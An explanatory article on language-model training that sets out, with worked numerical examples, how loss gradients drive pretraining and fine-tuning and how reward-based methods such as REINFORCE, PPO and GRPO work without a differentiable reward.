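# Black-Box Rewards and Differentiable Losses in Machine Learning Training

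## How language models are trained, and the question about kinds of learning

Training a neural network means adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs do well on some evaluation. Sometimes the evaluation is a formula that engineers write in advance to compare the network's output with existing data, and they use calculus to find the direction in which to change every number. In other cases, the network first produces something, such as a computer program or an answer to a mathematics problem, and then receives a single score from outside, such as whether the program passed its tests. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, usually go through both kinds of training.

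### Tokens, weights and gradients

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is" it might assign 0.8 to "Paris", 0.05 to "a", and spread the remaining 0.15 over everything else. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model also defines a probability distribution over complete answers. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a distribution over possible outputs, given an input, a policy.

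The probabilities come out of a long calculation whose adjustable constants are the weights. Large models have billions of them, and training changes the weights and nothing else. To know which way to change them, engineers define a loss: a number, computed by a known formula from the model's output and the training data, that is smaller when the output is better. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient is a list of derivatives, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose and the others stayed put. Every step moves each weight slightly against its own derivative:

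new weight = old weight − (step size × derivative)

Backpropagation computes billions of derivatives in one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, by applying the chain rule of calculus from the loss back towards the input. Measuring each derivative separately, by slightly changing one weight at a time, would take billions of runs.

A network with two weights shows the procedure. It multiplies its input by w₁ = 0.5, then the result by w₂ = 3. An input of 2 produces an intermediate value of 1 and an output of 3. Suppose the correct output in the data is 2 and the loss is the squared difference, which is 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (3 − 2) = 2. Since the output is w₂ times the intermediate value, the derivative with respect to w₂ is 2 × 1 = 2, and with respect to the intermediate value it is 2 × 3 = 6. One layer back, the derivative with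 respect to w₁ is 6 × 2 = 12. A step of size 0.01 moves the weights to 0.38 and 2.98, which reduces the output to about 2.26 and the loss to about 0.07.

Each link in this chain is a derivative, starting with the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. A formula for the loss provides that first derivative, but a person's verdict or the result of a test run does not, so training on such scores needs another way to determine how to update the weights.

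### Pretraining

In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) divide the usual training pipeline into pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and a final alignment stage, which can use reinforcement learning or other methods.

Pretraining uses very large collections of existing text. At each position in a document, the model receives the tokens so far and computes its distribution over the next one. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. In the example above, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, if the document continues with "Paris", and −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, if it continues with "a". No one needs to label the text, because the document already contains the right answer at every position. The model generates no text of its own during this stage. Even if it gave the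 true next token a tiny probability, its input at the next position still comes from the document.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, is unusually well documented because its builders released the data, the code and the intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining on crawled text, academic papers and other sources. A further 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" concentrated on code, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. A last 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, extended the length of text the models can handle. The midtraining data deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, so the kind of text does not clearly separate this stage from the next. Commercial developers disclose much less. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude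 Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the top bracket on the form, including software code, synthetic text, and the prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A pretrained model continues documents, which is not the same as answering questions. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and other stray text of the kind found on web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

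Supervised fine-tuning begins this change by training the model on prompts paired with good responses, written by people or, increasingly, by other models. The loss is the same next-token loss as in pretraining. According to PyTorch, though, the model reads the prompt but the loss covers only the response tokens, because the aim is to learn how to answer the question, not how to write it. As in pretraining, the text comes from outside the model, and the model is trained to give high probability to each response token in the data.

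### Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

In the third stage, the data supplies prompts, and the model writes the responses. Each complete response sampled from the model is a rollout. The rollout then receives a numerical score, called the reward, which training adjusts the model to increase.

When quality is a matter of taste, the reward usually comes from human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score. The reward model can then grade new rollouts without a person. When an answer can be checked, a program can grade it. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as replacing the learned reward model with a deterministic, rule-based verifier. A verifier might compare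 the final number in a solution with the known answer, or run a piece of code against its tests, and return 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Yang and colleagues add a third source of reward, a language model acting as judge.

The reward typically arrives once, at the end of the response. Yang and colleagues treat each token as an action and assign zero reward to every intermediate step, so a solution of several thousand tokens may receive a single number. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert writes the update as the direction in weight space that makes the sampled response more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the response was. A positive number makes the response more likely in future, and a negative number makes it less likely. Backpropagation still finds the direction, but it starts from the probability of the response, and the reward enters only as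 a multiplier.

The model must write its training text before it can learn from it, and most of the effort goes into this writing. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, separates the process into a generator that produces rollouts and a trainer that updates the weights from them. It finds that generation accounts for most of the running time and energy. Ettinger and colleagues report that in one representative run, a step took 1,000 seconds on average, and the trainer was busy for only 125 of them. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, cites a production run at Microsoft AI in which the median software-engineering rollout lasted 93 minutes and took 249 turns.

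In practice, training doesn't always follow the three stages in sequence. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, while its successor R1 alternated between supervised and reinforcement stages. Olmo 3 adds direct preference optimization before reinforcement learning. This step computes an ordinary loss from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses and needs no new rollouts during training. According to Lambert, by 2026 some developers were training many specialist models and merging their abilities into one.

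Developers have also shifted computing from pretraining to later stages, and training on rewards is no longer a minor final step. The RLHF Book reports that DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Lambert now cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that, for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, pretraining falls from 67% of computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are projections, and post-training includes more than reinforcement learning.

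### Instructive and evaluative feedback

Textbooks on reinforcement learning distinguish two kinds of feedback. Instructive feedback gives the correct output and does not depend on what the learner did. Evaluative feedback scores the output the learner produced. It gives no direct information about the alternatives, including whether any of them would have scored higher.

In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich illustrate evaluative feedback with a person looking for mobile-phone reception in an unfamiliar place. The caller walks around watching the signal indicator, which shows how strong the signal is at the current spot but not where it would be stronger. To find out whether a spot is the best available, the caller has to try others, including some that turn out worse. In the supervised version, someone tells the caller where reception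 is best in several example places, and the caller has to generalize from those.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use instructive feedback, because the next token in the document is the right answer whether the model gave it a probability of 0.8 or 0.001. A verifier's pass or fail is evaluative feedback. It scores a failed proof 0 without providing a correct one.

Barto and Dietterich point out that anyone can turn a supervised task into a reinforcement task by using the loss to define a reward, with smaller losses mapping to larger rewards. They see little reason to do so, since the resulting problem is harder. In general, there is no way to turn a reinforcement task into a supervised one. The kind of feedback therefore depends on what the learner receives, not on the task alone.

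### The claim

Writers on AI often describe training in terms borrowed from biology or psychology. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman compares gradient descent, in both pretraining and fine-tuning, to human evolution. He reserves the comparison with human learning for what a trained model picks up from its prompt. An article from Harvard compares reinforcement learning in language models to operant conditioning, which the psychologist B. F. Skinner used to train rats to press levers for treats.

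A competing claim is that how feedback reaches the weights is a better basis for sorting the stages of training than the terms "evolution" and "conditioning". Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning would then belong together, because both pass the derivative of a known loss back through the network. Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning would be separate, because it mostly relies on black-box feedback, where the learner uses only the value of an evaluation and never its derivative. Each group would be a learning mode, a kind of learning defined by the information the feedback contains and how it reaches the weights.

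The points behind this claim are familiar from teaching material. *Learning Through Exploration*, a set of lecture notes for a university course on reinforcement learning, contrasts a loss function, which the programmer wrote and can therefore differentiate, with an environment that is "external and opaque". It also notes that a reward carries no information about the actions the learner did not take, and that the learner's data depend on its own changing policy. It gives these as reasons why reinforcement learning needs its own methods and is harder than supervised learning. It does not propose a classification of kinds of learning, which would require deciding which of these points distinguish one kind from another.

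There are three places to draw the line:

- **The derivative.** Training methods differ in whether they use the derivative of the evaluation with respect to the model's output, or only its value.
- **Coverage.** They differ in whether the feedback bears on outputs that the learner did not produce, or only on the one it did.
- **The source of the samples.** They differ in whether the outputs in the training data come from the current model, which makes the training on-policy, or from somewhere else.

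Pretraining differs from reinforcement learning with a verifier in all three ways, so comparing only these two cannot show which difference matters.

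## The gradient of a next-token prediction loss

Backpropagation starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output logits. For next-token prediction, the derivative for each token is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token is the one that comes next in the text.

### From a sentence to a loss

Suppose a training document contains "On a clear day the sky is blue", and only four tokens in a toy vocabulary can follow "is": blue, grey, red and loud. The network processes the words up to "is" and produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, here (1, 2). In large models this list has thousands of numbers. The output layer is a table of weights with one row for each token. To get a token's logit, a raw score that can be any number, the layer multiplies the hidden state by the token's row, entry by entry, and adds the results. If the row for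 "blue" is (2, −1), its logit is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0. Let the logits of the other three be 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The four exponentials here are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true token, which here is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. It is called cross-entropy, and it measures the mismatch between the model's predicted distribution and one that puts probability 1 on "blue" and 0 on everything else. The other three outputs also get feedback, even though the formula mentions only the probability of "blue", because softmax computes that probability by dividing by the sum of all four exponentials.

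### The derivative for each token

In terms of the logits, written z, the loss is:

loss = ln(e^z(blue) + e^z(grey) + e^z(red) + e^z(loud)) − z(blue)

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to any logit is that token's exponential divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the token's predicted probability. The last term adds −1 for "blue", the true token, and nothing for the others. The derivative of the loss is therefore the predicted probability minus 1 for the true token, and the predicted probability for every other token. In the example, the gradient is (−0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4).

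Training moves against the derivative, so it raises the logit of "blue" and lowers the other three. It lowers "loud" the most because that was the most probable of the wrong tokens. One example corrects all four outputs, whereas a reward would score only the token the model sampled.

The chain rule gives the same result in two steps, which *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) sets out in detail. The derivative of the loss with respect to the probability of "blue" is −1/0.1 = −10. Raising the logit of "blue" raises that probability at a rate of 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit is −10 × 0.09 = −0.9. Raising the logit of "grey" lowers the probability of "blue" at a rate of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the derivative with respect to that logit is −10 × −0.02 = 0.2.

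*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes that the gradient divides by the token's probability, which gives unlikely tokens larger updates. Softmax cancels most of this effect at the logits. For a true token with probability 0.001, the division gives a factor of 1,000, but the derivative with respect to the token's logit is only −0.999. For a true token with probability 0.8, the factor is 1.25 and the derivative is −0.2. The unlikely token's derivative is therefore about five times as large, rather than 800 times.

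### From the logits to the weights

The next step back is from the logits to the output layer. As *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) shows, the gradient for each token's row is the derivative for its logit multiplied by the hidden state. For "blue" this is −0.9 × (1, 2) = (−0.9, −1.8). A step of size 0.1 changes the row from (2, −1) to (2.09, −0.82) and raises the logit from 0 to 0.45. Updating all four rows in this way, with the hidden state unchanged, gives:

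| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Derivative | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0 | 0.10 | −0.9 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| grey | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| red | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| loud | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 1.19 | 0.35 |

The loss falls from 2.30 to about 1.77. In practice, each row's gradient is a sum or average over every position in a batch of text, so the update for "blue" also includes the positions where "blue" was a wrong answer.

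The hidden state also gets a gradient, which is the sum of the four rows, each multiplied by the derivative for its logit. Backpropagation carries this gradient into the earlier layers, as it did in the two-weight network.

Those earlier layers get a compressed version of the correction, because a hidden state has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) measured this compression in five families of language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. The part of the logit gradient that the output layer cancels during backpropagation was 95% to 99% as long as the whole gradient. The surviving part is perpendicular to the cancelled part, so by Pythagoras' theorem it is still 14% to 31% as long as the whole.

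The gradient for the earlier layers is still exact, because no change to the hidden state could have moved the logits in the cancelled directions. But Godey and Artzi argue that the compression slows learning. They trained models of about 2 billion weights that differed only in the width of the output layer's channel. The model with a channel of 4,096 numbers reached the 32-number model's final loss about 16 times sooner. A width of 32 is extreme, however, and going from 2,048 to 4,096 improved the average benchmark score by only 0.55.

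### Teacher forcing

The sentence "On a clear day the sky is blue" has eight words. If each word is one token, the model makes seven predictions: "a" from "On", "clear" from "On a", and so on up to "blue". It makes each prediction from the real text, not from its own earlier guesses. Researchers call this procedure teacher forcing, and *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) credits it to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser.

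Since the whole input is known in advance, the network can process every position at once. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) describes the causal mask, which makes this safe by stopping each position from using any token after it. Without the mask, the model could copy "blue" from the input instead of predicting it. A passage of 2,048 tokens therefore gives 2,047 predictions, each with its own loss, in one forward pass. Generating the same passage would take a separate pass for each token.

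The drawback is that the model continues only real text during training, but continues its own words, including its mistakes, when it generates an answer. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. One remedy, scheduled sampling, randomly replaces some of the true tokens in the training input with tokens from the model. Fahes and colleagues compared it with ordinary teacher forcing when fine-tuning Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on mathematics. Scheduled sampling scored 46.4% on the school-level problems of GSM8K, compared with 44.7% for teacher forcing, but made no difference on MathQA, another problem set.

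Their own method did better, scoring 49.3% on GSM8K. It blends the input for each true token with an average over the model's predictions at that position, which come from one extra pass over the real text. Results got worse with more than a few extra passes, each building on the previous pass's predictions. They suspect that using so many passes strays too far from the teacher forcing used in pretraining.

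Experiments on pretraining also show the value of real text as input. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish a token's two roles, as a target the model learns to predict and as context for later tokens. They replaced about 10% of the context tokens and left the targets unchanged. Some models were trained with random replacements, and others with plausible ones that a small language model chose to fit the preceding words. The models trained with plausible replacements had higher loss on clean text. A plausible wrong word followed by the original continuation resembles what scheduled sampling produces, although here the replacements came from a separate model.

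### Loss gradients and pathwise gradients

Writers often call the pretraining gradient "pathwise", a word that has a narrower meaning in the literature on gradient estimation. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) covers averages over random samples whose distribution depends on the parameters being trained. Changing the parameters changes both the samples and their evaluation. A pathwise estimator expresses each sample as a function of the parameters and independent noise, then differentiates the evaluation through the sample.

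For example, let a sample be w plus noise, with w = 3, and let the evaluation be the squared distance from 2. If the noise is 0.5, the sample is 3.5 and the derivative with respect to w is 2 × (3.5 − 2) = 3. If the noise is −0.5, the derivative is 1. Both are pathwise gradients, which exist only because the sample changes with w.

In pretraining, the samples are passages of text, and no change to the weights alters a passage that someone has already written. *Learning to Query History* (2026) shows what follows from this. The aim is to lower the average loss over the data distribution. Since this distribution doesn't depend on the weights, the derivative can move inside the average:

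gradient of the average loss = average of the gradients of the individual losses

Averaging the gradients from a batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss. If the model makes a random choice during the calculation, averaging alone is no longer enough, because the weights also affect how likely each choice is.

The two cases also differ in where the noise comes from. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) notes that the cross-entropy gradient is fully determined for a fixed input and label. Mohamed and colleagues distinguish between noise from sampling a model and noise from choosing a batch of data. Next-token prediction has only the second kind.

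The loose use of "pathwise" probably comes from more general formulas. In *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) derive a single gradient formula for calculations that mix random and deterministic steps. It has a score-function term for random steps whose probabilities depend on the parameters, and a "pathwise derivative term" for the parameters' influence on the loss through differentiable functions. They treat an ordinary classification loss as the special case with no random steps, which leaves only the pathwise term even though there is no sample to differentiate through.

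Calling the pretraining gradient a loss gradient avoids the confusion. Loss gradients and pathwise gradients both use the derivative of the evaluation, so the first of the three possible dividing lines does not separate them. They differ in where the samples come from. Pretraining uses existing text, while the pathwise case uses samples from a distribution that training changes.

### Noise in the text

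A loss gradient can be exact for its passage and still be a poor guide to language in general. Suppose the four probabilities in the example match how often each word comes next in similar contexts: "blue" 10% of the time, "grey" 20%, "red" 30% and "loud" 40%. The model has nothing left to learn here, but a passage ending in "blue" still produces the gradient (−0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), and one ending in "loud" produces (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, −0.6). Weighted by how often each word occurs, the four gradients average to zero.

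*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) splits the gradient into two parts. The first is the model's error, which is the difference between its probabilities and the true ones, and it shrinks as the model improves. The second is sampling noise, which is the difference between the true probabilities and the single token that appeared. This noise averages to zero, but neither scale nor training removes it from an individual example.

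Teoh measured gradient noise in models with extra output heads that predict tokens further ahead. One part of those heads' gradient depends on the token that actually appeared, and the other depends only on the model's own predictions. The first part's signal-to-noise ratio was 4.1 times lower than the second's in a model with 167 million weights, and 4.6 times lower in one with 1.2 billion. Removing the noisier part improved next-token prediction compared with standard multi-token training. The extra heads don't need that part because they can learn from the model's own next-token predictions. The main next-token loss gets its training signal only from the text, so training has to average out the noise over many examples.

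The size of a gradient doesn't show whether a surprising token is noise or useful information. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) argues that the positions where the model is least certain dominate the updates in fine-tuning. If the model gives the true token a probability of 0.1, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit is −0.9, whether the token is an important fact or a digit in a stranger's phone number. The fact may recur in other documents, where its gradients add up, while training on the digit can at most make the model memorize that number.

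In the extreme case of purely random text, where all 50,256 tokens in a vocabulary are equally likely, the lowest average loss any model can reach on new text is ln 50,256, about 10.8. The derivative for each token that appears is still almost −1. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (Ru, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on data containing up to 20% random tokens, with a few tokens more frequent than the rest. Loss on the random text fell very slowly, and at the 20% level, loss on clean text rose by only about 1%.

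Random tokens do more harm when they are scattered through ordinary sentences than when they appear in long stretches. A model can recognize a long stretch of gibberish from the preceding tokens, but it cannot predict from a normal sentence that the next word will be wrong. If a random token replaces the target in 10% of such positions, the gradients no longer average to zero at the true probabilities. A model that fits this data perfectly gives the right word only about 0.9 times its true probability, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, to its loss on clean text. When Yuan and colleagues corrupted 10% of the targets in this way, random tokens did more damage than plausible ones, with a difference in loss of 0.06 to 0.09. They found the reverse when they corrupted the context.

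## The gradient of a reward that can only be observed

Training can change how often a model produces outputs that score well even when the reward, such as a test result, has no derivative. Backpropagation cannot start from such a reward, so training uses the derivatives of the model's probabilities instead.

### From the average reward to a gradient

Let y be one complete output, p(y) the probability the model gives it, and r(y) the reward it would receive. The aim is to raise the average reward, which is the sum over all possible outputs of probability times reward:

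average reward = Σ p(y) r(y)

The next step is to take the gradient with respect to the weights, written ∇. A change in the weights makes an output more or less likely, but it doesn't change the reward for that output. A program that passes its tests will pass them whichever model wrote it. Each r(y) is therefore a constant, and only p(y) has a derivative:

∇ average reward = Σ r(y) ∇p(y)

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because it covers every possible answer. Sampling could estimate it if it were an average, with each term multiplied by the probability of its output. The log-derivative identity puts it in that form. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so

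∇ ln p(y) = ∇p(y) / p(y), and therefore ∇p(y) = p(y) ∇ ln p(y)

Substituting this into the sum gives

∇ average reward = Σ p(y) × [r(y) ∇ ln p(y)]

The right-hand side is the average of r(y) ∇ ln p(y) over outputs drawn from the model. To estimate it, a program samples an output, observes its reward, and multiplies the reward by the gradient of the output's log-probability. This estimate is called the score-function gradient because statisticians call ∇ ln p(y) the score, which is unrelated to the score a verifier gives.

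The derivative of the reward does not appear in these lines. Schulman and colleagues point out in their work on stochastic computation graphs that the estimate stays valid when the reward jumps from one value to another or when the outputs are discrete, as tokens are. Only the probabilities have to change smoothly with the weights. A learned reward model is a neural network, so it has derivatives, but the standard methods use only the number it returns.

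Backpropagation still computes the gradient of an answer's log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The derivative of each token's log-probability with respect to the logits is the same as in pretraining, except that the sign is reversed and the sampled token replaces the true one. The reward then multiplies the result. In practice, engineers give the software a surrogate loss, −reward × ln p(sampled output), with the reward held constant, and run the usual backward pass. If the rollout includes replies from a search engine or another tool, the probabilities of those replies don't depend on the weights, so they have zero gradient and don't need to be known.

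Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of methods REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The factor is the step size, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a reference value, and the eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability. Williams proved that if every weight has the same step size, the average update equals that step size times the gradient of the average reward. He also covered networks whose only random step is the choice of output, as it is in a language model. In these networks, one ordinary backward pass computes all the eligibilities.

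An older name for the estimator is "likelihood ratio". If a small change in the weights raises the probability of an output from 0.100 to 0.101, the ratio of new to old is 1.01, and ∇ ln p(y) is the rate at which this ratio changes with the weights.

### The four-token example with a reward

In the earlier example, the model gave "blue", "grey", "red" and "loud" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the next word in the training text was "blue". Suppose instead that the model samples one of the four tokens and receives a reward of 1 for "blue" and 0 for anything else.

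Nine times in ten it samples a wrong token, the reward is 0, and so is the update. One time in ten it samples "blue", and the update to the logits is (0.9, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4), exactly the direction in which the next-token loss would have moved them. Without a reference value, then, a pass-or-fail reward amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. The average update is a tenth of that vector:

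0.1 × (0.9, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4) = (0.09, −0.02, −0.03, −0.04)

The two updates have the same direction here, but the average reward update is a tenth as long. The average reward is the probability of "blue", while the loss uses the logarithm of that probability, which divides the gradient by the probability itself, 0.1. If the model had given "blue" a probability of 0.001, the average reward update would be a thousandth as long as the loss update.

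The reward gradient estimate is also much noisier than the loss gradient. The "blue" component of the update is 0.9 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.9 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.27, three times its mean of 0.09. Averaging over n samples divides the standard deviation by √n, so reducing the error to 10% of the mean requires √n = 30, or 900 samples. If the probability of "blue" is 0.001, it requires about 100,000. The loss gradient gives the "blue" component exactly from a single example, because the text contains the answer.

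### Baselines

The reference value in Williams's formula is the baseline, and the reward minus the baseline is the advantage. Subtracting any constant b from the reward leaves the average update unchanged, because the subtracted part averages to zero:

Σ p(y) × b ∇ ln p(y) = b Σ ∇p(y) = b ∇ Σ p(y) = b ∇ 1 = 0

The first step uses the log-derivative identity again. The last step holds because probabilities add up to 1, so their sum doesn't change with the weights. The proof requires b to be independent of the sampled output, but b can depend on the prompt, so a hard question can have a lower baseline than an easy one.

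In the example, a natural baseline is the average reward, 0.1. The advantage is then 0.9 for "blue" and −0.1 for the other tokens:

| Sampled token | Probability | Update without a baseline | Update with a baseline of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.1 | (0.9, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4) | (0.81, −0.18, −0.27, −0.36) |
| grey | 0.2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.01, −0.08, 0.03, 0.04) |
| red | 0.3 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.01, 0.02, −0.07, 0.04) |
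| loud | 0.4 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.01, 0.02, 0.03, −0.06) |
| Average | | (0.09, −0.02, −0.03, −0.04) | (0.09, −0.02, −0.03, −0.04) |

Failures now change the model too. When it samples "grey", the logit of "grey" falls and the other three logits rise in proportion to their tokens' probabilities. The logit of "loud", which is also wrong, therefore rises four times as much as that of "blue".

The baseline improves precision only slightly in this case. The standard deviation of the "blue" component falls from 0.27 to 0.24, and the number of samples needed for a 10% error from 900 to about 710. A baseline matters far more when all the rewards share a large offset. If "blue" earned 11 and the other tokens 10, every sample would push up its own token by a large amount, and a 10% error would require about 132,000 samples without a baseline. Subtracting the average reward of 10.1 restores the advantages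 in the table and brings the number back to about 710.

Williams described a worse consequence of leaving out the baseline. If a unit chooses between two outputs and both earn positive rewards, whichever it samples becomes more likely, so training can settle permanently on the worse one. With a baseline between the two rewards, every update makes the better output more likely. The average reward is not the baseline that minimizes the variance of the update. In the four-token example, a baseline of about 0.16 minimizes it for the update as a whole. In simulations by Peter Dayan that Williams cited, training with the variance-minimizing baseline was only slightly faster than with the average reward, and Williams thought a convincing advantage had yet to be shown.

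### PPO and clipping

The derivation assumes that the outputs come from the current model. After one update the model has changed, so the old rollouts no longer strictly meet this assumption. But generating rollouts takes most of the training time, so engineers want to make more than one update from each batch.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the method that most early RLHF systems used, usually called PPO. It replaces the log-probability with the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. At the start of each batch the ratio is 1, and the gradient of ratio × advantage is the ordinary score-function gradient. As the updates accumulate, the ratio moves away from 1, and PPO stops rewarding further movement beyond a limit:

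objective = the smaller of (ratio × advantage) and (clipped ratio × advantage)

The clipped ratio stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. Suppose "blue" had a probability of 0.10 at sampling and a positive advantage. Once its probability rises above 0.12, the clipped term is the smaller one, and because that term is constant, this sample's gradient is zero. Similarly, a sample of "loud" with a negative advantage has no further effect once its probability falls from 0.40 to below 0.32. If an update moves a probability the wrong way, for example by lowering "blue" to 0.08, the unclipped term is the smaller one and its gradient still pushes "blue" back up. The probabilities can still move past the clipping thresholds, because other samples can push the same weights further.

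The 2017 experiments covered seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε at 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82. Without clipping, the average was −0.39, mainly because one task scored far below the random policy. Replacing clipping with a penalty on changes to the policy gave an average of 0.74 at best. These policies had only two layers of 64 units each, so the exact scores are weak evidence about language models, but repeated updates on stale samples cause the same difficulty in models of any size.

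PPO gets its baseline from a second network, called the value function or critic, which it trains to predict the final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. In language-model training, the critic is usually another large language model that outputs a single number. Lambert counts four models in a full PPO setup for RLHF: the policy, the reward model, the critic, and a frozen copy of the starting model used to penalize the policy for drifting too far from it.

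### GRPO and the group baseline

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper baseline. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. It keeps PPO's clipping but has no critic. The advantage of each answer is

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so the update makes the tokens in the two correct answers more likely and those in the other six less likely.

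The rarer outcome gets the larger weight. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If seven are correct, the single failure gets −2.65.

If all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the standard deviation is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid computing 0/0, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes in its version for pass-or-fail verifiers. Every advantage is then zero, so these groups take as much compute to generate as any others but contribute nothing to the reward gradient. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight contain no correct answer. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, 92% of them contain none, and neither do 53% of groups of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used.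 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an earlier edition of Lambert's book, says that engineers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because the advantage depends entirely on comparisons within the group.

The group average includes the reward of the answer it is subtracted from, so it isn't quite a legitimate baseline. In a group of eight, this shrinks the average update to seven eighths of its proper length without changing its direction. A variant called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) avoids this by comparing each answer only with the other seven. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because the divisor differs between prompts. Prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves get extra weight relative to those it solves half the time, so GRPO no longer follows the gradient of the plain average reward.

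*DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to a 7-billion-weight model, using about 144,000 school and competition problems. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Those scores are low by current standards. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) later described using the method on a general-purpose model, and *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes the whole field as having converged on baselines computed from several responses to the same prompt.

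### When rewards barely vary

More samples reduce the noise in an estimate, but they don't help if the quantity it estimates is itself close to zero. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that this happens whenever a model's answers to a prompt all earn nearly the same reward. For rewards between −1 and 1, their theorem states that

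length of the gradient for one prompt ≤ 6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output in tokens and γ measures how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the upper limit on the gradient falls by a factor of 100. The bound doesn't depend on the average reward. A prompt on which every likely answer is equally bad gives almost no gradient, just like one on which every likely answer is equally good. The loss gradient has no such weakness, since a very unlikely correct answer in the training data still produces a derivative of almost −1 at its logit.

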